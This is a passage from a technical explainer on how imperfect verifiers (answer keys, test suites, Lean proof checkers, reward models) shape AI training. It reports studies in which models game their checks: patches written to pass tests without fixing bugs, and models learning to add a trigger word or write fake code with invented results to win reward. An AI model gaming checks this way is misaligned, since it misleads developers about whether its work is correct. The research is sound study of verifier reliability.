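| CodeContests (programming), published tests | 1 | 0.09 | 75% | 20.7% |
| TACO (harder programming), published tests | 1 | 0.12 | 94% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles), format and range rules | 1 | 0.65 | 81% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model looks for its own errors | 0.99 | 0.88 | 49% | 46.3% |

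The published tests catch nearly the same share of wrong programs on both programming sets, TACO and CodeContests. The kept data is much worse on TACO because the model starts with 15 wrong programs for each correct one, compared with 3 on CodeContests. To get the share of wrong programs in the kept TACO data below 5%, a check would have to keep fewer than 4 of every 1,000 wrong programs. On OlympiadBench, the model rejects so few of its own answers that the error share hardly changes, even though about 96% of those rejections are correct.

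### Audit the rejected outputs too

In practice, developers have to estimate the rates from a labelled sample, because a developer with trusted labels for every output would not need a check. Labelling only the outputs that the check kept gives the error share of the training data, but doesn't show whether the check works. An error share of 8.3% could come from a good check on a weak generator, or from a useless check on a generator that was already wrong 8.3% of the time.

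The audit therefore needs a random sample from each pile. Let *k* be the fraction of all outputs that the check keeps, *a* the share of kept outputs that are wrong, and *b* the share of rejected outputs that are wrong. Then:

- ψ = *ka* / [*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*]
- φ = *k*(1 − *a*) / [*k*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *k*)(1 − *b*)]

The weights *k* and 1 − *k* are easy to forget. In the worked example, a developer who labels 200 kept and 200 rejected outputs would find about 17 errors among the kept outputs and 175 among the rejected ones. Without the weights, the developer would estimate ψ as 17/192, or 9%. This is less than half its true value, because kept outputs make up 72.5% of everything generated but only half of the sample.

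The rejected outputs also show which correct ones the check loses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. One of them audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Such a check discards good data and biases the remaining data towards the formats it recognises.

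The number of labels needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the check kept 60 of 300 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for ψ is about 16% to 25%, and the error share of the kept data is between roughly 7% and 10%. If the check kept none of the 300, ψ could still be as high as 1%. That rate would be harmless for most generators, but at TACO's odds of 15 to 1 it would leave 13% of the kept data wrong.

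Errors in the audit's labels can also distort the estimate of ψ. If auditors mark 2% of the correct outputs as wrong, a perfect check on the same 1,000 outputs will appear to keep 14 of 314 wrong ones, a ψ of 4.5%. For a very good check, auditors' mistakes may account for much of the measured error.

### Errors that the check keeps as readily as correct answers

So far the calculation has treated all 300 wrong outputs alike. Suppose instead that 250 are slips and 50 come from a misconception built into both the generator and the check, such as a wrong rounding rule. The check keeps 5% of the slips and 95% of the misconceptions, the same rate as for correct answers. An audit would still find about 60 of the 300 among the kept outputs, and ψ would still be 0.20.

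In the later rounds, the slips disappear but nothing removes the misconceptions, so the misconceptions rise from 5% of the data towards 50/750, or 6.7%.

It gets worse if the check favours them even slightly. Suppose it keeps all 50 misconceptions and 10 of the 250 slips, which is 60 once more. Each round now removes 5% of the correct answers and none of the misconceptions, so the ratio of misconceptions to correct answers grows by a factor of 1/0.95. It starts at 1 to 14 and passes 1 to 1 after about 52 rounds. All three versions give the same audit result in the first round:

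| Rounds of checking | Share wrong: all errors kept at 20% | Share wrong: slips kept at 5%, misconceptions at 95% | Share wrong: slips kept at 4%, misconceptions at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| 52 | under 0.1% | 6.7% | 50.7% |

A second audit, on the next model's outputs, would show whether all errors are alike. If they are, ψ is still 0.20. If the check keeps 95% of misconceptions, ψ rises to 0.76, because most of the remaining errors are now of the kind it misses. If it keeps all of them, ψ is 0.84 in the second round and 0.99 in the third, which is above φ, so the error share starts to rise. The keep rate for wrong outputs depends on both the check and the generator, so a measurement goes out of date when the generator changes. Sorting the 60 kept errors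 by cause would give an earlier warning, since about 48 of them would share a cause.

The table also rests on several assumptions that a real loop may break:

- The next model reproduces the mix of correct and wrong outputs in its training data, and retraining adds no errors of its own.
- The check keeps each kind of output at the same rate in every round.
- The mix of questions stays the same.

The last of these almost inevitably fails, because selection favours questions that the model can already answer. If the model gets 500 easy questions right 90% of the time and 500 hard ones right 10% of the time, a perfect check keeps 450 easy answers and 50 hard ones. The kept data has no errors, but nine tenths of it comes from easy questions.

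### The breakdown point

How a model responds to wrong training examples is the least certain of these assumptions. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyze a model that averages errors away instead of copying them. Their data points form two overlapping clouds, one for each of two classes. A generator labels the points and gets a share *p* of the labels wrong, a check with keep rates φ and ψ filters them, and a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, trains on what remains. With unlimited data, they prove that the classifier's accuracy jumps from 100% to 0% as *p* passes the *breakdown point*:

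*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

(Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, since some points in overlapping clouds are impossible to classify with certainty.)

Solving *p*ψ = (1 − *p*)φ for *p* gives *p*\*, the error rate at which as many wrong labels as correct ones survive the check. With enough data the classifier follows the majority of surviving labels, so it learns the two classes correctly when *p* is below *p*\* and swaps them when *p* is above it. With no check, *p*\* is 0.5. With φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.20 it is 0.83, so a generator that mislabels four points out of five could still produce a perfect classifier.

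This condition is different from ψ being below φ, which means only that the check reduces the share of errors. It also depends on how many errors there were to begin with. On TACO, the published tests cut the odds of error about eightfold, but the generator is wrong 94% of the time, which is above the *p*\* of 0.89, so most of what survives is still wrong. A check can also raise the share of errors and still meet the condition. If a generator is wrong 10% of the time and a check keeps all its errors but only half its correct outputs, the error share rises to 18%. But the initial 10% is below the *p*\* of 0.33, so the theorem still guarantees a perfect classifier.

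That guarantee shouldn't reassure anyone who trains a language model, because it assumes that there are only two possible labels, that data is unlimited and that the check judges each example independently. Errors that push in the same direction across many examples do not cancel out. A language model that samples its answers in proportion to what it has learned will also tend to reproduce a 20% error rate in its training data, whereas a classifier that always gives the more likely label would avoid those errors.

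### Feng's experiments: eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a task with exact answers, predicting the eigenvalues of a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix. The matrix is a grid of 25 numbers, and its eigenvalues are five numbers that a standard program can calculate from the grid. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on 200,000 solved examples. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was below 1% of the total size of the true values.

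They then had the model produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix by beam search. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was correct. The candidate the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% it got when it wrote a single answer. The model often produced a correct answer but failed to rank it first.

Next they trained new transformers on the generator's single answers to fresh matrices. Each check kept every correct answer and a fixed fraction of the wrong ones. Varying that fraction moved *p*\* from 0.5 (keep everything) to 1 (keep no errors). With no check, a model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, was still worse than the generator. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. In a conference poster, Feng and colleagues report that, at a looser tolerance of 2%, the check kept about a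 fifth of 12 million answers and accuracy rose from 67% to 95%.

The new model began to beat the generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but the single-answer accuracy given above puts that rate at about 80%. At a *p*\* of 0.65, the check kept 54% of the wrong answers, so roughly two thirds of the training data was still wrong by the 1% standard. The two-class theory would predict failure with this data. Training probably succeeded because a wrong eigenvalue prediction can be a near miss that the model still learns from, whereas a wrong label in a two-class problem is the opposite of the correct one.

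In the unchecked runs, the training data had the same share of errors as the generator's output, yet the new model did worse than the generator, so retraining must have added errors. The odds rule doesn't account for these. The loop improves only if the check removes more errors than retraining adds, so a ψ only slightly below φ may not be enough.

The result also depends on which model trains on the selected data. In another experiment, with one million examples that each carried the best of 50 candidate answers, a transformer trained from scratch reached 84% accuracy at the 2% tolerance. Fine-tuning the generator on the same examples raised its accuracy from 66% to only 74%. A stronger model that started at 93% fell to 87% after fine-tuning on them.

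The news experiment replaced exact answers with a score. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. It then summarised every article in the collection, and they compared four ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

- the summaries that shared the most words with the professional one
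- those that a fine-tuned Llama-3 model found most predictable
- those that the generator itself found most predictable
- a random selection.

Selecting summaries by comparing them with the professional ones worked best, and training on the top eighth beat training on all the human summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. The generator's own selections were more useful, and the model trained on them outperformed the generator.

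The generator improved itself partly with outside information, which entered through the questions because seven eighths of the articles were new to it. Feng and colleagues also suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn from. Llama-3's failure shows that skill at a task does not guarantee skill at spotting another model's mistakes. The selector's preferences must line up with the generator's actual errors, and *p*\* measured whether they did. Feng and colleagues calculated *p*\* for scores by treating each summary as partly correct and partly wrong, and selectors with higher *p*\* produced better models.

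A developer can compare several checks before paying for training by calculating how much each one shrinks the share of errors in a sample with trusted answers. A check's accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. If 70% of outputs are correct, a check that accepts everything is 70% accurate but removes no errors.

### Youden's index and the three regimes

In reinforcement learning, the check supplies a reward for each output instead of filtering a dataset. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer the check accepts earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, a correct answer earns φ on average and a wrong one earns ψ. The gap between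 them is Youden's index:

*J* = φ − ψ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to derive an equation for *p*, the model's probability of answering a given question wrongly. In its simplest form:

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, the model learns and wrong answers gradually disappear. If *J* is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and the model only drifts at random. If *J* is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely until the model gives almost nothing else, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. The last factor makes learning fastest on problems of medium difficulty and stops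 it if the model never finds a correct answer.

*J* is positive exactly when ψ/φ is below 1, so Youden's index and the odds rule always give the same answer about whether a check shrinks the share of errors. They can differ greatly on how much it shrinks. For example, a check with φ = 0.3 and ψ = 0 and a check with φ = 1 and ψ = 0.7 both have a *J* of 0.3. Used as a filter, the first removes every error, while the second cuts the odds of error by only 30%.

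Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes by training Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They set the keep rates by randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts, trained for 1,410 steps, and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | φ | ψ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
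| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The collapse at −0.1 happened even though the check was only slightly worse than a coin toss. A small push in the wrong direction adds up over 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues think answer length may also have contributed, because failing models tend to write longer answers, and answers that ran past the length limit earned no reward even if they were on the right track.

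Rad and colleagues summarise the positive regime as "rate, not fate". In the equation, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends, so a check with *J* = 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. The experiment supports the direction of learning better than a common endpoint, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that the endpoint then depends on *J*, so extra training would not make up for a poor check.

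The two runs at *J* = 0.3 suggest that wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. The σ term in Rad and colleagues' equation helps explain this. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the strict check accepts very few answers, so σ is small and learning starts about 2.3 times as fast as with the lenient check. They attribute the difference to the speed of learning near the end of training, but that part of their theory predicts an advantage for the lenient check.

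*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry at lower noise. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained using GRPO with a clean check averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered the average to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%. *J* was 0.9 in both cases.

If a check's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, a developer can train on the rejections alone. Xu and colleagues did this with the checks in the table above, making rejected answers less likely and never directly rewarding accepted ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On average over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after ordinary GRPO and 52.9% after training on rejections alone.

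### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training tolerates more verifier error than the Python results above suggest. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple programming problems and scored it, roughly, by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for all 16 attempts together with a fixed probability. A noise rate of 20% therefore means φ = 0.8, ψ = 0.2 and *J* = 0.6 for a program that passes or fails all its tests.

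Clean training raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% noise, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean result, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The best score during training fell by about 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, where *J* is zero, the model improved on its starting score, because Plesner and colleagues left intact the part of the reward that penalizes answers without a properly marked block of code.

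The title claims more than these results support, though the text of the paper is careful about this. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The intervals cover variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so they provide little information about results on new problems.

The kind of noise also made the task easier. The noise inverted the results of whole groups, so each group's ranking of attempts was either intact or exactly reversed. On average, the training signal therefore keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2 × the noise rate. Flipping the results of individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group, and at a rate of only 10% it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though that figure comes from only two runs.

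Repetition probably helped too. Each problem came up about 33 times with newly drawn noise, so a false verdict could be followed by true ones. Rad and colleagues went through their problems only twice, and with *J* = 0.7 they lost more than a quarter of the improvement that clean rewards gave. A bug in the checking code would cause the same mistake all 33 times, and Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not model such persistent errors.

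Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A check's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a check that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models learned to open with it, mostly kept their sound arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi,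 accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. Accepting wrong answers at random, at a fixed rate, mostly only delayed learning.

The rates at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the check accepted answers close to the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that only answers on one side of the correct one passed. The narrower check made fewer mistakes at first, and so had a higher *J*, but it produced worse models, apparently because it rewarded them for consistently overshooting or undershooting. With both checks, the rate of wrongly accepted answers rose to nearly 100% during training, much as ψ rose from 0.20 to 0.99 in the misconception example.

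Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also cite a model-based check whose ψ rose from 0.32 to 0.83 when it judged stronger generators, even though the generators had not been trained against it.

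## Check against ground truth: answers, tests and proofs

A check's errors do more damage in training when they follow a pattern than when they are random, so a developer needs to know how each kind of check typically fails. Three automatic checks rely on ground truth that someone wrote before the model produced its output: an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement to prove. Gupta and Joshi class tests and proof checkers as execution-based checks because a computer runs what the model wrote, whereas an answer checker only compares the result with a reference.

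| | Answer key | Tests | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Extracts the final answer and compares it with the key | Runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | Checks that each step of a formal proof follows logically |
| What a pass establishes | The final answer matches the key | The program works on those inputs | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
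| Main cost | Writing the key | Writing the tests and running every program | Translating the problem and writing out every step |
| Typical false acceptance | A lucky guess, or a right answer after faulty steps | A bug that no test reaches | A proof of something weaker than intended |
| Typical false rejection | A right answer in an unexpected format | A correct program that breaks an unstated assumption in the tests | A sound argument for a mistranslated statement that nobody can prove |

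### Reference answers

An answer checker finds the final answer in the model's text, puts it in a standard form and checks whether it equals the answer key. It may compare characters, allow a small numerical difference, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate every form a correct answer could take. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives examples that such rules can miss, including answers with units, such as "3 hours", and different ways of writing 0.5π.

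Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers checkers accept are correct, but checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In mathematics, φ is therefore about 0.9 and ψ is close to zero, so filtering loses some good data but lets few errors through.

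*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines which kinds of correct answer checkers reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran them through four common checkers. Any rejection was therefore a mistake, so nobody had to label the results by hand. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default setting of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression and reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The percentages don't predict losses in real training, because models do not produce these variants equally often, but they do show which repairs are easy.

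Xin also found a false acceptance that an average would hide. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. If the key is 50,000, any whole number within 5 of it passes. A model trained on counting problems with large answers would earn full reward for such near misses.

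False rejections are less dangerous, though models adapt to them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. They also report a remedy, TinyV, that sends only the rejected answers to a small language model to be rechecked. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Zhu and Kang, whose work the survey covers, found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers they collected from a model were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

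### How DeepSeek-R1 used its checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the best-known pipeline built on such checks. The first stage applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared them with an answer key or ran them against tests. Training lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. First-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

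The resulting model, R1-Zero, was good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore had it write several solutions to each of thousands of questions, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had another model polish them. Human annotators helped set the style and checked rewritten solutions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this small set and ran reinforcement learning again.

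In the next stage, the latest model wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, a procedure called *rejection sampling*. It also discarded reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left 395,285 samples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science and 10,395 in logic. DeepSeek added 177,812 general samples, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745.

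| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 1444 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on the small polished set | 59.0% | 1534 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 1687 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the 804,745 samples | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8% | 2029 |

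Fine-tuning on the filtered answers raised the AIME score by about 4 points, roughly one problem out of 30. The reinforcement learning just before it had added 15 points. The filter also tilted the data towards subjects that are easy to check, since mathematics and code make up 97% of the reasoning samples. For some questions, DeepSeek had its own DeepSeek-V3 model compare the answer with the reference instead of using a rule-based check. The paper does not report how many answers the filter rejected.

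Smaller projects do publish the share of attempts that pass their filters. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models for weather reporting, 31.7% of attempts by a 4-billion-weight model passed, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-weight model. An attempt passed only if it earned full credit for its answer and logged a call to the tool that the question required. The project kept at most two attempts per question, which stops easy questions from filling the dataset. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) ran two rounds with a stricter filter, which combined correctness with rules on format and on how much the model said before its final answer. Only 221 of 1,320 attempts, about one in six, passed the first round.

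Some pipelines also filter the questions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) started with 84,641 reasoning chains and removed problems that were always or never solved, which left 19,543. Such problems teach the model nothing in GRPO because every answer in the group earns the same reward. The pipeline then translated the remaining reasoning into formal logic, ran it to check it, and removed duplicates, which left 14,117 samples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original chains, so this pipeline transfers one model's skill to another and is not in itself a feedback loop.

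For programming, DeepSeek had to build many of its own tests because 7,655 of its problems came from two competition sites that do not publish their official test cases. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests, and DeepSeek used human programmers' past submissions to choose which to keep. It discarded any test that failed submissions known to be correct, then selected tests that exposed submissions known to be wrong.

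### What tests let through

A program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs they don't cover, so test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. HumanEval, for example, is a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on it fell by up to 19% to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Rajan asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch that passed alongside the official fix on new inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests passed a patch that behaved differently from the official fix in 22.4% of 49 tasks. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Different behaviour is not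 always wrong, and for Sonnet 5.5 the difference showed up on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

Ordinary training data gives a better idea of how often wrong fixes pass when nobody is attacking the tests. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model, all written differently from the official fix. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from that fix. A reviewing model classed most of these differences as harmless or unclear, and 6.9% of all 873 patches as wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the cases.

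Tests also reject correct programs, for example when they require a detail that isn't in the task description. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### The leaky test-suite study

Reward noise that is redrawn on every attempt partly averages out, as it did for Plesner and colleagues. A weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how this affects training, after preregistering the design and main hypotheses.

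Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Five runs used MBPP's original tests for the reward, about three per problem. Five others used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from the MBPP+ extension. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang scored both sets of models with the extended tests on 292 problems kept out of training, and repeated the experiment on deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

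During training, about 15% of the Qwen programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extended tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failures and found that 47.6% of the programs were wrong, which is roughly 7% of all the rewarded programs. The rest failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Among the same kind of failures, 45.4% of the DeepSeek programs and 62.8% of the Llama programs were wrong, though the Llama audit was less thorough.

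The errors did not become more common during training. For Qwen, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests was 14.5% early on and 15.2% late, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. New 800-step runs on Llama and DeepSeek also showed no increase, although the Llama runs could have missed a rise of about four percentage points. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

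The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on the held-out problems the models trained with the extended tests were only 0.2 points ahead on average, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. This small gap offers limited reassurance that the leak is harmless, because training improved scores on the held-out MBPP problems by only 2 to 3 points in total.

The average also combines two different groups of problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and flagged the problems where programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On the 77 flagged problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

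GRPO can do little to correct such errors. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a problem and the only two that pass the tests are both wrong. Both get more than the group's average reward, so training makes them more likely. If one of the two were right, both would still get the same reward, so training would not favour the correct one. Across the three models, in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, none of the passing programs also passed the extended tests.

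Any lasting harm should appear on held-out problems with similarly weak original tests. On those problems, the Qwen models trained with the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, compared with 0.03 points on the remaining MBPP problems. But five problems account for 60% of that 1.6-point gap, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern. There is strong evidence that training rewarded real bugs on identifiable problems, but it is still uncertain whether those rewards made the models worse. Results could also differ for larger models or longer programs.

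### What a proof checker certifies

A proof can cover every possible case, which a finite set of tests usually cannot. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Lean removes that difficulty for proofs written in its language.

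However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found several kinds of mistakes.

Some translation errors come from Lean's own conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives 0. The rule *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* holds for integers but fails for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. A translator who picks the wrong type of number can turn a true theorem into a false one, and the checker will then reject every attempted proof.

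Other mistakes make a problem too easy. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal, so a proof of the inequality alone would earn full credit. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, so a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

The original problem can also be wrong. One problem asks for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, sets *u* = *y* − 2*x*, and gives the solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 1 this means *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. Swapping *x* and *u* corrects the formula, which then gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides equal 16. The Lean version repeats the wrong formula and leaves out the definition of *u*.

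Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tools on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The tools raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these counts can't be read as an error rate.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning matters more in a training loop than for a single famous theorem. Many mathematicians will read the theorem's statement, but a loop may need thousands of translations, most of them written by a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. It presumably accepted the rest because the translation did not match the question.

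Developers also need to make sure that the kernel checked the proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could let a command report success without ordinary kernel verification. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version of Lean and listing the axioms behind each proof. To confirm the statement, a person has to read every definition and assumption. Software can help by looking for contradictory assumptions and small counterexamples.

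Anyone who has a model write the checks should audit them on real outputs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to test whether proposed counterexamples to theorems were valid. One researcher judged 177 of these counterexamples by hand, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and traced no mistake to the programs. A sample of 101 could still miss a fault that affects up to about 3% of accepted counterexamples.

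### When a right answer should count as an error

Gupta and Joshi point out that whether faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as a false acceptance depends on what the developer wants to reward. The developer should reject faulty steps if the next model will imitate the whole solution, because they are wrong training data, or if people will rely on them. If only the final answer matters and reinforcement learning covers many varied questions, an occasional lucky success does less harm, because a bad method will lose reward on other questions.

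Multiple-choice questions need the most care because a model can guess the right answer. DeepSeek's science questions for reinforcement learning had four to eight options. A model that guesses among four options will be right in about 4 of 16 attempts, and a filter that checks only answers would keep those solutions even though their reasoning is worthless. A developer can remove the options, or keep solutions only for questions that the model answers correctly far more often than chance. *Zephyrus-R1*'s rule that the model must call the required tool also excludes some guesses, without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

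### How to strengthen a test suite

The studies by Zhang and Rajan suggest a practical order of work:

1. Before training, sample about 16 programs per task and run them on both the existing tests and a larger generated set. Zhang's audit predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false acceptances.
2. Inspect the disagreements before blaming the programs. In Zhang's study of Qwen, about half of them were not bugs.
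3. For each confirmed bug, write a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong program fails, and run both to make sure. Of the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan, 61.9% failed on the official fix.
4. Measure progress on tasks that the model has not trained on, since a weak suite can inflate the training reward.

Rajan also had a model judge whether new tests would catch wrong patches. In 61 of the cases where the model judged that they would, running the tests could show whether it was right, and it was wrong in 30. When Rajan required tests to pass the execution check in step 3, the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Thorough repair can still take a lot of labour. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes each.

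### Subjects with no such check

Checks for some tasks are too slow to use at scale. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. Other tasks, such as creative writing, role-play and most advice, have no answer key. For these, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and reward models, which are trained to score answers. It added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

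A program can still check parts of these tasks, such as the length of a summary or whether its figures match the source, but a person or another model has to judge whether the summary covers what matters.

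## Use human review, and know what it misses

Human review is the usual external check where no automatic test exists. A doctor, for example, can recognize dangerous advice without a program that defines safe advice. The review is external only to the extent that the reviewer's judgement did not come from the model.

Human judgement enters a feedback loop in three forms:

- A *label* gives the answer, such as the diagnosis for an X-ray.
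- A *comparison* picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt.
- *Approval* accepts or rejects a single output, as when an editor passes a draft or a user clicks thumbs-up.

People cannot rate the millions of outputs that training produces. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human comparisons or ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and train the generator to score well with the reward model. Any habit the raters share can end up in the reward model, which then applies it to every output it scores.

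### Labels, and reviewers who learn from the model

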